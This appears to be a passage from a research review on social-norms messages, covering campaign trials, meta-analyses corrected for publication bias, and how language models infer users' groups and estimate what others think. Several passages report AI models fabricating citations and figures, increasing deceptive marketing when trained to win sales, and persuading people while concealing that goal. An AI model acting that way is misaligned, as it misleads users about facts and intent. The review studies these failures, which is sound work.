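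*Perception and Reality* (Wechsler et al., 2003) used national surveys to compare 37 colleges that ran social-norms campaigns on drinking with 61 that did not. Drinking did not fall at the campaign colleges on any of seven measures. Two measures, drinking in the past month and the total amount drunk, rose at those colleges, with no similar rise at the others. The campaigns may not have caused the increase, since colleges chose whether to run one and those with a growing problem had more reason to. The campaigns also varied in quality, and some students may hardly have seen them.

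Randomised trials avoid the first of these problems, but their results conflict. DeJong and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 18 colleges and found that students drank less at those with a campaign. They repeated the trial at 14 other colleges and found no effect (2009). They suspected that campaigns are less effective where many bars and shops near the campus sell alcohol.

The broadest assessment is a review by Foxcroft and colleagues (2015) for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It covered 70 trials, with about 45,000 students, of posters, letters and personal feedback that compared a student's own drinking with the norm. Some kinds of feedback had statistically detectable effects after four months or more, but they were tiny. In one comparison, students who usually had nearly 14 drinks a week had about one fewer. The reviewers concluded that the benefits were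 too small to matter in practice. Drinking is a hard test for a norm message, because a poster about the whole college has to compete with what students see their friends drink.

### Beliefs and attitudes

In some trials, researchers first asked people what they believed about others, so they could see whether a message corrected a mistake. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. This is pluralistic ignorance about what others approve of, so a message correcting it concerns an injunctive norm.

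The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives of men who had heard the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. More of them had also had an interview. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance.

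Few other trials have found that one piece of information had such lasting effects. The design helps explain why, since the figure described people in the same room, surprised most of the men, and affected a decision they needed to make only once. Signing up may itself have led to some of the later applications, so the results do not prove that the corrected belief lasted for months.

Opinions on carbon taxes shifted more briefly. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed 2,688 American adults two short films in August 2022. The first introduced climate change and, for a random half, included 30 seconds on a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans supported steps to make the country carbon neutral by 2050. The second either explained how a carbon tax works or, as a placebo, told the history of plastic. The four groups therefore saw the norm, the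 explanation, both or neither.

Before the films, participants guessed on average that 57.5 per cent of Americans supported carbon neutrality. The norm segment raised the average estimate by about seven points, which closed roughly 60 per cent of the gap to the true figure. In the updating formula from the previous section, this corresponds to the typical viewer giving the poll one and a half times as much weight as her own guess. Estimates of support among friends and family moved much less, by about three points even among people who had guessed too low. People evidently doubted that a national figure applied to those they knew.

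Support for a carbon tax was 64 per cent in the group that saw neither message. It was 4.3 percentage points higher with the norm, 4.3 points higher with the explanation and 6.4 points higher with both. The norm raised support as much as the three-and-a-half-minute explanation did, even though the norm concerned the general goal and did not mention the tax. None of the films changed how participants divided a possible $100 prize between themselves and two environmental organisations, one of which campaigns for a carbon tax. That organisation received about $10 on average from the group that saw neither message.

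Between February and March 2023, Fang and Innocenti questioned about 80 per cent of the participants again, using a different study title and researcher name to hide the connection. The norm segment's effect on support had fallen to 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, and its effect on people's estimates of national support had also disappeared. The effect on support shrank partly because some people in the comparison group had since come to support the tax, so the film may have led some people to support it sooner than they would have otherwise.

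One effect lasted. Strong opposition to the tax was 22 per cent among people who had seen neither the norm nor the explanation, and 5.4 points lower among those who had seen both. Neither message had this effect alone. The norm segment had also made people about five points less likely to regard the explanation as politically biased, chiefly among Republicans. A norm message may therefore matter more for how people receive the argument that follows it than for the opinion it changes directly. This evidence comes from one experiment in which the researchers tested several outcomes, though the result survived a correction for that.

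### When a higher figure leads people to do less

In the carbon-tax experiment, learning that others agreed made people slightly more favourable. When there is work to be done, learning that others plan to do it can instead encourage free-riding. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*. Before a national election, a large party in a western European country emailed a survey to its supporters, and 1,411 replied without knowing that they were part of an experiment. The median supporter believed that 10 per cent of party members planned to canvass door to door for votes. A random half then read that 37 per cent had said in an earlier survey that they planned to.

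Supporters who read the true figure planned to canvass for about one day less than the others, who planned four days on average. Canvassers also recorded each door they visited in the party's smartphone app, and these records show that the informed supporters knocked on 13 fewer doors, a reduction of 38 per cent from an average of 35. The estimate for doors is imprecise and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual level. The effect on a combined index of plans and behaviour, which the researchers had specified in advance, is statistically significant.

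The party's organisers had expected the opposite. Their emails to supporters included the line "Everybody goes from door to door! Participate as well!" In this campaign, such messages may have reduced the time canvassers gave to the party. The reduction came from people with weaker ties to the party, such as those who were not members or had never canvassed. The messages did not clearly reduce canvassing among people with strong ties or in places with a close-knit local branch. When Hager and colleagues later asked supporters why, many said in effect that the party needed them less if others were already helping. Those who would do more mentioned their identity as supporters or the enjoyment of taking part.

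The canvassing figure also shows how an accurate norm message can mislead, because it reported what members planned to do. In the experiment, 49 per cent of supporters planned to canvass but only 12 per cent did. Someone who stayed at home because 37 per cent of members planned to canvass was therefore relying on people most of whom did not go.

Beshears and colleagues (2015) found a reduction that free-riding cannot explain, because no employee benefits from a colleague's saving. They sent employees of an American manufacturer enrolment forms for a retirement savings plan, a setting much like the share plan in the opening example. Some of the forms gave the share of colleagues of a similar age who had already joined. Among workers whom the company did not enrol automatically, this information reduced enrolment from roughly 10 per cent to 6 per cent. The researchers' best explanation was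 that workers who learned they were far behind their colleagues became discouraged and saw less point in starting. A chatbot that told the employee in the opening example about her 68 colleagues could discourage her in the same way.

### How large is the average effect?

Single trials range from clear successes to clear failures, so researchers have tried to calculate an average effect. They usually express it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. If *d* is 0.1, a randomly chosen person who received the message has about a 54 per cent chance of doing better than the average person who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

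*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 440 estimates for nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. The average was 0.34 for nudges that provide information, a group that includes norm messages. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data to allow for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish results that show an effect and leave out those that don't. The overall average fell to 0.04, and the average for the information group was close to zero.

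The sizes of the trials explain how publication bias can produce an effect from almost nothing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

participants in total. For a *d* of 0.1, that is around 3,100 people. A trial with only 960 people reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be about 0.13 or more. If journals print the trials that cross this line and researchers file away the rest, the printed average will be above 0.13 even when the true effect is far smaller.

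In the largest recent review of norm messages on health, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) collected 89 randomised trials from developed countries. The trials included 85,759 people, an average of about 960 each. The average effect was *d* = 0.1 before correction for publication bias and disappeared afterwards. They concluded that norm messages do not improve health behaviour and that health agencies should try something else.

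Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about environmental interventions in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. They reanalysed 144 estimates that an earlier team had collected from 91 field studies, and reported separate results for social comparison, the category closest to norm messages. The table shows the averages from these reviews, where positive numbers mean change in the desired direction.

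| Review and category | Average *d* before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, corrected by Maier and colleagues: all nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Papakonstantinou and colleagues: norm messages on health | 0.1 | no effect |
| Hardaker and colleagues: all climate interventions | 0.093 | 0.000 |
| The same: social comparison (32 estimates) | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| The same: towel reuse, all kinds of message (18 estimates) | 0.168 | 0.023 |
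| The same: household energy, all kinds of message (47 estimates) | 0.094 | 0.005 |

How reliable the figures in the right-hand column are depends on the method of correction. Both recent reviews used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many statistical models and gives most weight to those that predict the data best. Some models assume that journals favour significant results, while others assume only that smaller studies report larger effects, and estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. In the climate data, nearly all the weight went to a model of the second type.

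But small studies can have larger effects for legitimate reasons. A researcher with 80 households can explain the message at every door, while a supplier with 80,000 sends a letter. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models based on study size, the average effect for all climate interventions was 0.064, and the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. For social comparison, the estimate was 0.021, and the data were still about four times as likely if the true average was zero than if it was not. The evidence therefore suggests that social comparison has a very small average effect, but it does not establish that the effect is exactly zero.

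A *d* near zero is consistent with Allcott's results from 600,000 households, because households differ enormously in how much electricity they use. If the standard deviation is 60 per cent of the average (an illustrative figure), a 2 per cent saving is a *d* of only 0.02/0.6, or 0.033. By the formula above, a trial would need about 29,000 households to detect it reliably. Among the studies with more than 500 participants in each group, Hardaker and colleagues found a similar average *d* of 0.028 before correction and 0.021 after it. A supplier with millions of customers may still find a 2 per cent saving worthwhile.

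Government trials can help avoid publication bias because the teams that run them keep records of every trial, published or not. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of two American "nudge units", which design and test such messages for public agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. These figures cover reminders, simpler letters and other methods as well as norms. They suggest that a letter or email can realistically be expected to add 1 or 2 points, compared with nine in the first towel trial.

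One objection to these averages is that they combine messages as different as a poster about drinking and a letter about unpaid tax, so an average near zero could include some messages that help and others that do harm. Hardaker and colleagues found that the true effect varies between studies, but not by much. Other methods have held up better under the same scrutiny. According to *Small on average*, a sciencenews.dk report on research into diets and food waste, changing the setting in which people choose, such as by making the plant-based meal the default, still had an effect after correction for publication bias.

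### Norm messages in recent megastudies

A megastudy tests many methods at once on the same outcomes, with one comparison group. This makes the results easier to compare, and the researchers report every condition together, including the unsuccessful ones. Three megastudies on climate change have included norm messages, and a norm message on its own was not the most effective method in any of them.

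In the first, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 methods in 63 countries, three of which were based on norms. Participants could complete a tedious number task to have trees planted. None of the methods increased the effort people put into the task, and several reduced it.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 conditions among 7,624 Americans who already believed in climate change. In one condition, 428 people read national poll results about what other Americans thought. In another, 426 people guessed each figure before seeing the correct answer, which should make any surprise more noticeable. Neither version increased people's intentions to act or to share news and petitions about the climate. Imagining oneself in a future damaged by climate change increased intentions to act the most. These were stated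 intentions, and people who already accept the problem may have less to learn from such polls.

The most recent of the three concerns advocacy, such as writing to a politician or donating to a campaign. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 conditions, including one with a norm message, on 31,324 American residents. Participants in that condition saw a graph showing that a growing number of Americans, now 57 per cent, were angry about their country's inaction on climate change. This is a *dynamic* norm message because it reports how a norm, in this case a feeling, is changing. According to the supplementary materials by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, participants also read a quotation from a worried mother, explained why they thought anger was growing and described a time when they or someone they knew had felt it. The condition therefore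 did not test the norm message alone.

It raised indices of public and financial advocacy by about four percentage points each and an index of political advocacy by about two, after allowing for the time each condition took. The political increase could be due to chance. About 27 per cent of participants signed up for a climate organisation's newsletter, compared with 22 per cent in the comparison group, who had watched a film about tying knots. It had no clear effect on whether participants signed a petition or were willing to join a march.

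In the study's main analysis, the gain in financial advocacy was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In the norm condition, 71 per cent of participants completed the questions about advocacy, compared with 61 per cent in the comparison group. If the people who dropped out of the two groups differed, that could explain part of the gap in results. After a cautious correction for dropout, only three conditions were still clearly effective, and the norm message was not one of them. The researchers contacted participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether any effect had lasted.

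The most consistently effective condition raised public advocacy by ten points. Its main themes were that campaigns succeed and that taking part feels good, but it also included a norm message that 80 per cent of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, while many people assume the figure is only 60. A follow-up study separated the two main themes and found that both contributed. The norm message's own effect is unknown. It may have added nothing, or norm messages may be more useful as part of a longer appeal, as one was alongside the explanation of the carbon tax.

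### What predicts success

Four conditions recur in the trials that worked: the norm was true and surprising, the group was close to the reader, the behaviour was easy, and the message was repeated. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no significant differences between types of message, delivery methods, areas of health or groups of people, so the four conditions are mostly inferred from comparing individual trials.

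Surprise has the best theoretical support, since telling people what they already believe doesn't change what they think the norm is. A lack of surprise could also explain some of the failures. According to the University of Innsbruck, only ten of the 89 health trials checked whether people had misjudged the norm. In many of the others, there may have been no misperception to correct. Young men in Riyadh had misjudged the norm, and correcting them changed what many of them did.

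But surprise can also push behaviour in the wrong direction. The canvassers were surprised by how many others planned to help, and the low users of electricity may have been surprised by how much their neighbours consumed. Changing the perceived norm is not enough by itself, either. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a review of research on eating less meat, describes experiments by Weikertová and colleagues (2024) in which a message about the trend towards meatless diets changed what people believed about the trend, but the pooled effect on preferences for vegetarian meals was only 0.07.

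Most of these trials used figures from real polls or records, so they provide little evidence about how well false figures would work. But the effect lasts longer when the figures are true, because a student who sees her friends drinking every weekend will eventually discount a poster that contradicts what she sees.

Evidence is mixed on whether norm messages work better when they describe a group close to the reader. Describing a closer group helped in the first towel trials and in the tax letters, where adding "in the UK" increased the effect slightly. The German hotel trials did not confirm that mentioning guests who had stayed in the same room works better. Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, in *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, combined studies of dynamic norm messages about the environment and found that messages describing a general group worked better than those describing a specific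 one. A trend across a whole country may sound more lasting than a trend in one canteen, which could be a fad. A reader can also more easily tell when a claim about her own canteen is wrong. The same analysis found that messages worked better when they combined a descriptive norm with an injunctive one, as the San Marcos messages did by adding a smiling face.

The difference between easy and demanding responses is clearest where the same people could give both. Participants in the carbon-tax experiment became more willing to say they supported the tax, but no more willing to donate to a group campaigning for it. Before the results came out, 25 forecasters, most of them graduate students, accurately predicted the change in opinion but wrongly expected donations to rise. The climate-advocacy megastudy fits this pattern less well, because the norm message increased newsletter sign-ups but not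 petition signatures, which take little more effort.

The strongest evidence is for repetition, and nearly all of it comes from home energy reports. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) followed households for several years. After each of the first few reports, people cut their energy use within days, then slid back until the next one arrived. As they received more reports, they slid back less. When the company stopped sending reports to some households after about two years, the effect shrank by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, probably because people had formed habits or replaced appliances. People saw the 30-second segment on carbon neutrality only once, and its effect was gone within six months.

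## What language models can say about what other people think

A printed campaign usually starts with a survey and gives every reader the same figure. A chatbot can make a statement about other people on request, with or without a survey. It has to choose a group the user cares about, estimate what that group thinks or does, and work the estimate into the conversation. Language models write fluently whether or not they have good information, so users can learn little about an estimate's accuracy from how well it is written.

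### Choosing the group

The user has often already named a suitable group. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. A quarter of those concerned the user's job or education, and only 1.5 per cent mentioned age. Users will therefore often have told a chatbot what they do for a living, perhaps while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

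A model has to infer other characteristics. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described themselves, then used an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer the age, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model puts the wrong people in a category or misses people who belong there. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, which was divided into four brackets. Always guessing the most common age bracket would have scored 0.23. For country and gender, the first 5 per cent of a user's history was typically enough.

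The errors were systematic. The model labelled half of the women as men, placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain, and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over as belonging to that age group. In its written explanations, it treated technical skill as a sign of being male, Western and young. A chatbot that reasoned this way might tell a Pakistani woman who writes software what American men in the industry do.

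Political leanings also show in conversations about other things. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave GPT-4o forum posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Using only posts outside the politics category, it scored 0.69 on the site Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, where random guessing would score 0.5. It also rated its own confidence, and its most confident answers were the most accurate, so a chatbot could mention a political group only when it was fairly sure. A chatbot's task is harder, though, because everyone in the sample was either a Republican or a Democrat. Among 212 of the Indian users in Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama scored only 0.52 for voting preference. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

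Neither study involved sending anyone a message, so neither shows that naming the right group makes a norm message more persuasive. The next section covers experiments on personalised persuasion, which address that question. People can also belong to a group without caring about it. Bicchieri's research on sanitation found that neighbours were not a reference group, and a chatbot would not have discovered this just by correctly inferring where someone lived.

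### Estimating what the group thinks

Models do best on everyday norms in the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 555 Americans rated how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. Four models then predicted the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behaviour and place. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points and were more accurate than at least 98 per cent of the people.

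The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the people were giving their own opinions. The ratings also measure approval, an injunctive norm, not how often people laugh at job interviews. Still, the result shows that text contains a lot of information about what Americans find acceptable.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they did not account for people reading hymns and prayers there. An employee who checks one chatbot's claim with another therefore gets less confirmation than she might think, because both may be wrong in the same way.

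Language models are much less accurate about differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, covering 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average combination, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more about how cultures differ on these.

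Asking in the local language helped only a little. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest or second closest to the ones they gave for the United States. A user in Lagos who reads that "most people" find something rude may therefore be getting an estimate for Americans.

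Errors were larger in less developed societies, although much of this gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that models also failed to reproduce Singaporeans' answers on immigration and ethics, so wealth and internet access do not guarantee good estimates.

Political opinions are harder for language models to estimate than manners. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini how 20 groups of Americans, defined by ideology, race and gender, had answered 84 policy questions in a large survey. Its estimate of a group's average answer was off by 14.7 per cent of the response scale. On a yes-or-no question, that is an error of about 15 percentage points in the share who said yes.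 The errors were largest for conservative groups.

A campaigner who wants to surprise people with what others think also needs to know what they currently believe. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether language models can predict such beliefs, using a survey from 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 per cent of people would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but people believe that only 43 per cent would. The researchers gave four models facts about each country, including the share of people willing to pay, and asked them to estimate what the public believed that share to be. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 percentage points, as good as a statistical model built for the purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by about 15. All four models did worse in poorer and less connected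 countries.

The table shows each error as a fraction of the length of its scale, so that errors on different scales can be compared. The comparison is only rough because the questions and models also differ.

| Study | What the models estimated | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Strimling and colleagues | Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour | 8 to 10 per cent |
| Powdthavee and Geiger | Beliefs in 125 countries about others' willingness to pay | 5 to 15 per cent |
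| Gong and colleagues | Policy opinions of 20 groups of Americans | 15 per cent |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Ratings of everyday behaviour in 90 societies | 14 to 19 per cent |

Models can also misjudge what others feel. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a study of reactions to people who break social norms, open models overestimated how often onlookers would feel angry by up to 27 per cent, and commercial models overestimated contempt among acquaintances and strangers by up to 18 per cent. A user who asks what people will think of her may therefore be told that they will judge her more harshly than they actually would.

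### Simulated respondents

All these figures come from asking a model directly for an average or a percentage. Another method, called silicon sampling, is to have the model play many people, put the question to each and combine the answers. This is usually less accurate, even though it more closely resembles a real survey. When Gong and colleagues tried both methods, the simulated respondents' average answer was further from the truth than the direct estimate in 73 per cent of cases. Often all 20 simulated members of a group gave the same answer.

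This lack of variety matters for norm messages because it makes a divided group look unanimous. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that simulated Americans of all backgrounds gave nearly identical answers about how they had voted in the 2024 presidential election, although real voters split almost evenly. A chatbot that relied on such a simulation could tell people that nearly all Americans voted the same way.

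The two methods can give different results for which answer is most popular. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that this happened for 37 per cent of the questions in the World Values Survey, averaged over three models. The percentages that models stated directly were closer to the spread of human opinion, but still far from it. Across six models and three sets of questions, most of them chosen because groups disagree about them, about 29 per cent of the answers would have to move to a different option to match the real results.

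Describing the simulated people in more detail does not necessarily help. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models play respondents from 30 European countries. Given only age and gender, the models could not rank the countries, and the typical correlation with the real averages was -0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and political views, did not consistently improve the results, and averaging the real results of neighbouring countries predicted a country's average more accurately than the models did. A statement about "Polish women in their forties with a degree" might therefore reflect little more than the model's assumption about Poland.

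Larger models pick up some differences between groups within a country if they start from a real figure. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group had answered. The models got the direction of the difference right about 80 per cent of the time, counting an unchanged figure as half right. About 6 per cent of answers would have had to move to match the group's real results, compared with about 7 per cent when the national figure is repeated unchanged in surveys of this kind, so most of the accuracy came from the figure the models were given. Imam sells a competing product, but reports that the Claude models beat it on new questions. A chatbot that can search the web is likely to improve its accuracy more by finding a real survey than by reasoning about the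 group.

### Putting the estimate into words

A precise number from a chatbot can give the false impression that someone has counted. In Strimling and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 gave ratings to two decimal places, but they clustered at a few values such as 3.25, 6.75 and 7.85, so the decimals carried hardly any information. When a chatbot has no records to draw on, "68 per cent" may similarly be a habitual way of writing "a clear majority".

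How often chatbots make up percentages about other people is not well established, and the closest evidence is about other kinds of fabrication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that in experiments between 2023 and 2025, models hallucinated 20 to 91 per cent of the citations they produced, depending on the model and the date. This matters for norm messages because a user who doubts a percentage may ask for its source. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 replies that 25 models gave to real users and found false or unsupported content in 31 per cent. The rate was 60 per cent for questions about mathematics and numbers, but those include calculations, which is a different task from reporting a survey.

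Commercial goals can make unsupported claims more likely. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write parts of online shops. Adding business goals such as "maximize sales and revenue" to the instructions raised the share of parts with at least one deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points. One of these designs was a norm message without its sample size, showing products with high ratings but not the number of reviews.

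Vague wording avoids false precision, but people may misunderstand it. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people and models described the proportions of things in pictures. People used "most" mainly for 91 to 100 per cent, whereas models trained to follow instructions used it mainly for 51 to 60 per cent. If the same holds in conversation, a chatbot might write "most of your colleagues" for just over half of them, and an employee might read it as nearly all. This is only a possibility, because describing colleagues differs from describing pictures.

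Chatbots often describe a feeling as common without saying how many people have it. The transcripts in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, contain phrases such as "very common" and "completely normal". "Very common" is a descriptive norm message. "Completely normal" may convey approval as well as frequency, because it can also mean that nothing is wrong with the feeling.

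### An estimate that is wrong by 15 points

Suppose the employee asks what percentage of her department has joined the share plan. The chatbot has no enrolment records and estimates 68 per cent, but the true figure is 53 per cent. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that errors of this size are common.

If the developer has compared the chatbot's earlier estimates with real figures and found an average error of 15 points, the chatbot can work out how much its estimate is worth. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation is then 15/0.8, or about 19 points. This has several consequences:

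- There is an even chance that the true figure lies between 55 and 81 per cent, and an even chance that it lies outside that range.
- There is about one chance in six that fewer than half of her colleagues have joined, so even "most" could be wrong.
- The estimate is about as reliable as asking six colleagues chosen at random, because a survey of k people has a standard deviation of √(0.68 × 0.32 / k), which equals 0.19 when k is about 6.

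An honest reply might be, "I can't see your company's records. I'd guess between 55 and 80 per cent, but there's an even chance it's outside that range. HR should have the real number."

The wording affects what she ends up believing. As before, her own guess is 40 per cent and is worth ten observations. If she reads "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined" and takes it as a full count, the updating formula gives (4 + 68)/110, or 65 per cent. If she counts the chatbot's guess as six observations, it gives (4 + 4.1)/16, or about 51 per cent, which is much closer to the true figure of 53 per cent. The true figure is just outside the range in the honest reply, as it will be about half the time, but the reply includes a warning about this.

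The calculation depends on the developer knowing the typical error for this kind of question. Gong and colleagues tried to predict such errors using only a question's wording and the group it concerned. They could predict about half of the variation in how well the model's distribution matched the real one, but only about a quarter of the variation in the error of the average. Their method would need new testing for a question about share plans. The errors may also be mostly in one direction, in which case asking the chatbot again would not reduce them.

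### Placing the claim in the conversation

A chatbot can mention what other people think or do before it gives a reason, after the user hesitates, or in a question that assumes the norm. In the carbon-tax experiment, viewers who saw the poll before the explanation were less likely to consider the explanation biased, which suggests that the order may matter. Models can easily produce any of these versions, but much less is known about whether their timing is good or serves the user.

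Language models are known to have trouble keeping a claim consistent through a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's view on moral and safety questions. When the first model appealed to norms, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 63 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 22 per cent. Across all five techniques, GPT-5's rate ranged from 61 to 73 per cent. These were positions on what is right, not estimates of what others think, and no people took part. But the result raises the possibility that a chatbot will first tell a user that opinion is divided and then, after enough pushback, tell her that most people agree with her.

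### What a chatbot can do that a poster cannot

A chatbot can choose a different comparison group for each user. Home energy reports already compare each household with similar neighbours, but they use meter readings, while a chatbot may infer both the group and the figure it gives for that group. Researchers have tested how well models infer people's groups and, separately, how well they estimate norms. They do not appear to have tested whether a norm message about an inferred group influences people more than one about a general group.

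A chatbot can also respond to doubts. A reader can dismiss a poster by deciding that "most people" are unlike her. If an employee tells a chatbot that her department is different, it can instead describe people in her pay grade, and then new parents in her pay grade. Each switch makes the message harder to dismiss, but it also requires an estimate about a smaller group, about which the model probably has less information. Experiments with chatbot conversations include such exchanges, but testing this advantage would require comparing the same norm message with and without replies to doubts.

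Finally, a chatbot can reword the claim and repeat it later in the conversation, or weeks afterwards if it remembers earlier chats. Repetition worked for home energy reports, but each report contained new meter readings. Its effect in chatbot conversations about norms appears to be untested. A repeated guess contains no new evidence, but a user who neglects correlation may count it again each time. If the employee hears the estimate of 68 per cent three times and treats each as six new observations, her perceived norm rises from 51 to 58 per cent.

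## Experiments with chatbots told to appeal to norms

If choosing the group, answering doubts and repeating a claim make a norm message more persuasive, chatbots told to appeal to norms should be persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes an experiment that partly tests this. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They used 19 language models and 707 political positions, such as that the UK should allow police to use live facial recognition in public.

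Each participant used a scale from 0 to 100 to answer three questions about one position, discussed the position with a model for two to ten turns, and answered the questions again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Most people in the comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or working from home. The persuading models had instructions to win support for the position without revealing this goal. Participants knew that they might be talking to an AI, and the researchers explained the study's purpose afterwards.

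The researchers also gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, while the norms prompt told it to show that other people agreed. The table compares the other seven prompts with the basic one, averaged over the project's three studies.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Change in views, compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
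| Information | Present facts, evidence and research | +2.29 points |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the other methods | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that others agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 |

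The norms prompt therefore worked about as well as the basic one. The standard error was 0.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.5. This is a precise result for research on norm messages, and it rules out a large average advantage in changing political opinions.

In this experiment, telling a model to rely on norms added nothing to telling it to be persuasive. Under the basic prompt, the models moved people's views by 8.34 points compared with the group that talked about other things, and the norms prompt did about as well. Norm messages may still have had an effect, but to tell how much of those eight points came from them, we would need to know what else the models said.

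### What the norms prompt allowed

Under the norms prompt, the model had to "begin by establishing shared community membership" and give examples of how others in the user's community might see the issue. It also had to use "concrete statistics about local support" where possible, mention endorsements from respected figures, and emphasise growing momentum.

The prompt did not forbid arguments. It described norms as the model's "primary persuasive tool", which implies that the model could use others, and told the model to stay flexible enough to answer the user's questions. The instruction to connect individual choices to their impact on the community is close to a request for an argument about consequences. If a user objected that a policy would cost too much, a model following this prompt could have discussed the cost.

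The other prompts also allowed norm messages. The debate prompt listed public opinion as something a model could bring up, the mega prompt included the norms instructions as one option, and a model with the basic prompt could still cite polls. The experiment therefore compares conversations with more emphasis on norms to conversations with less.

The prompt also combined different kinds of norm. Growing support is a descriptive norm, while an endorsement expresses approval and may persuade people because the endorser is an expert. The prompt as a whole could show no effect because one part helped and another did harm.

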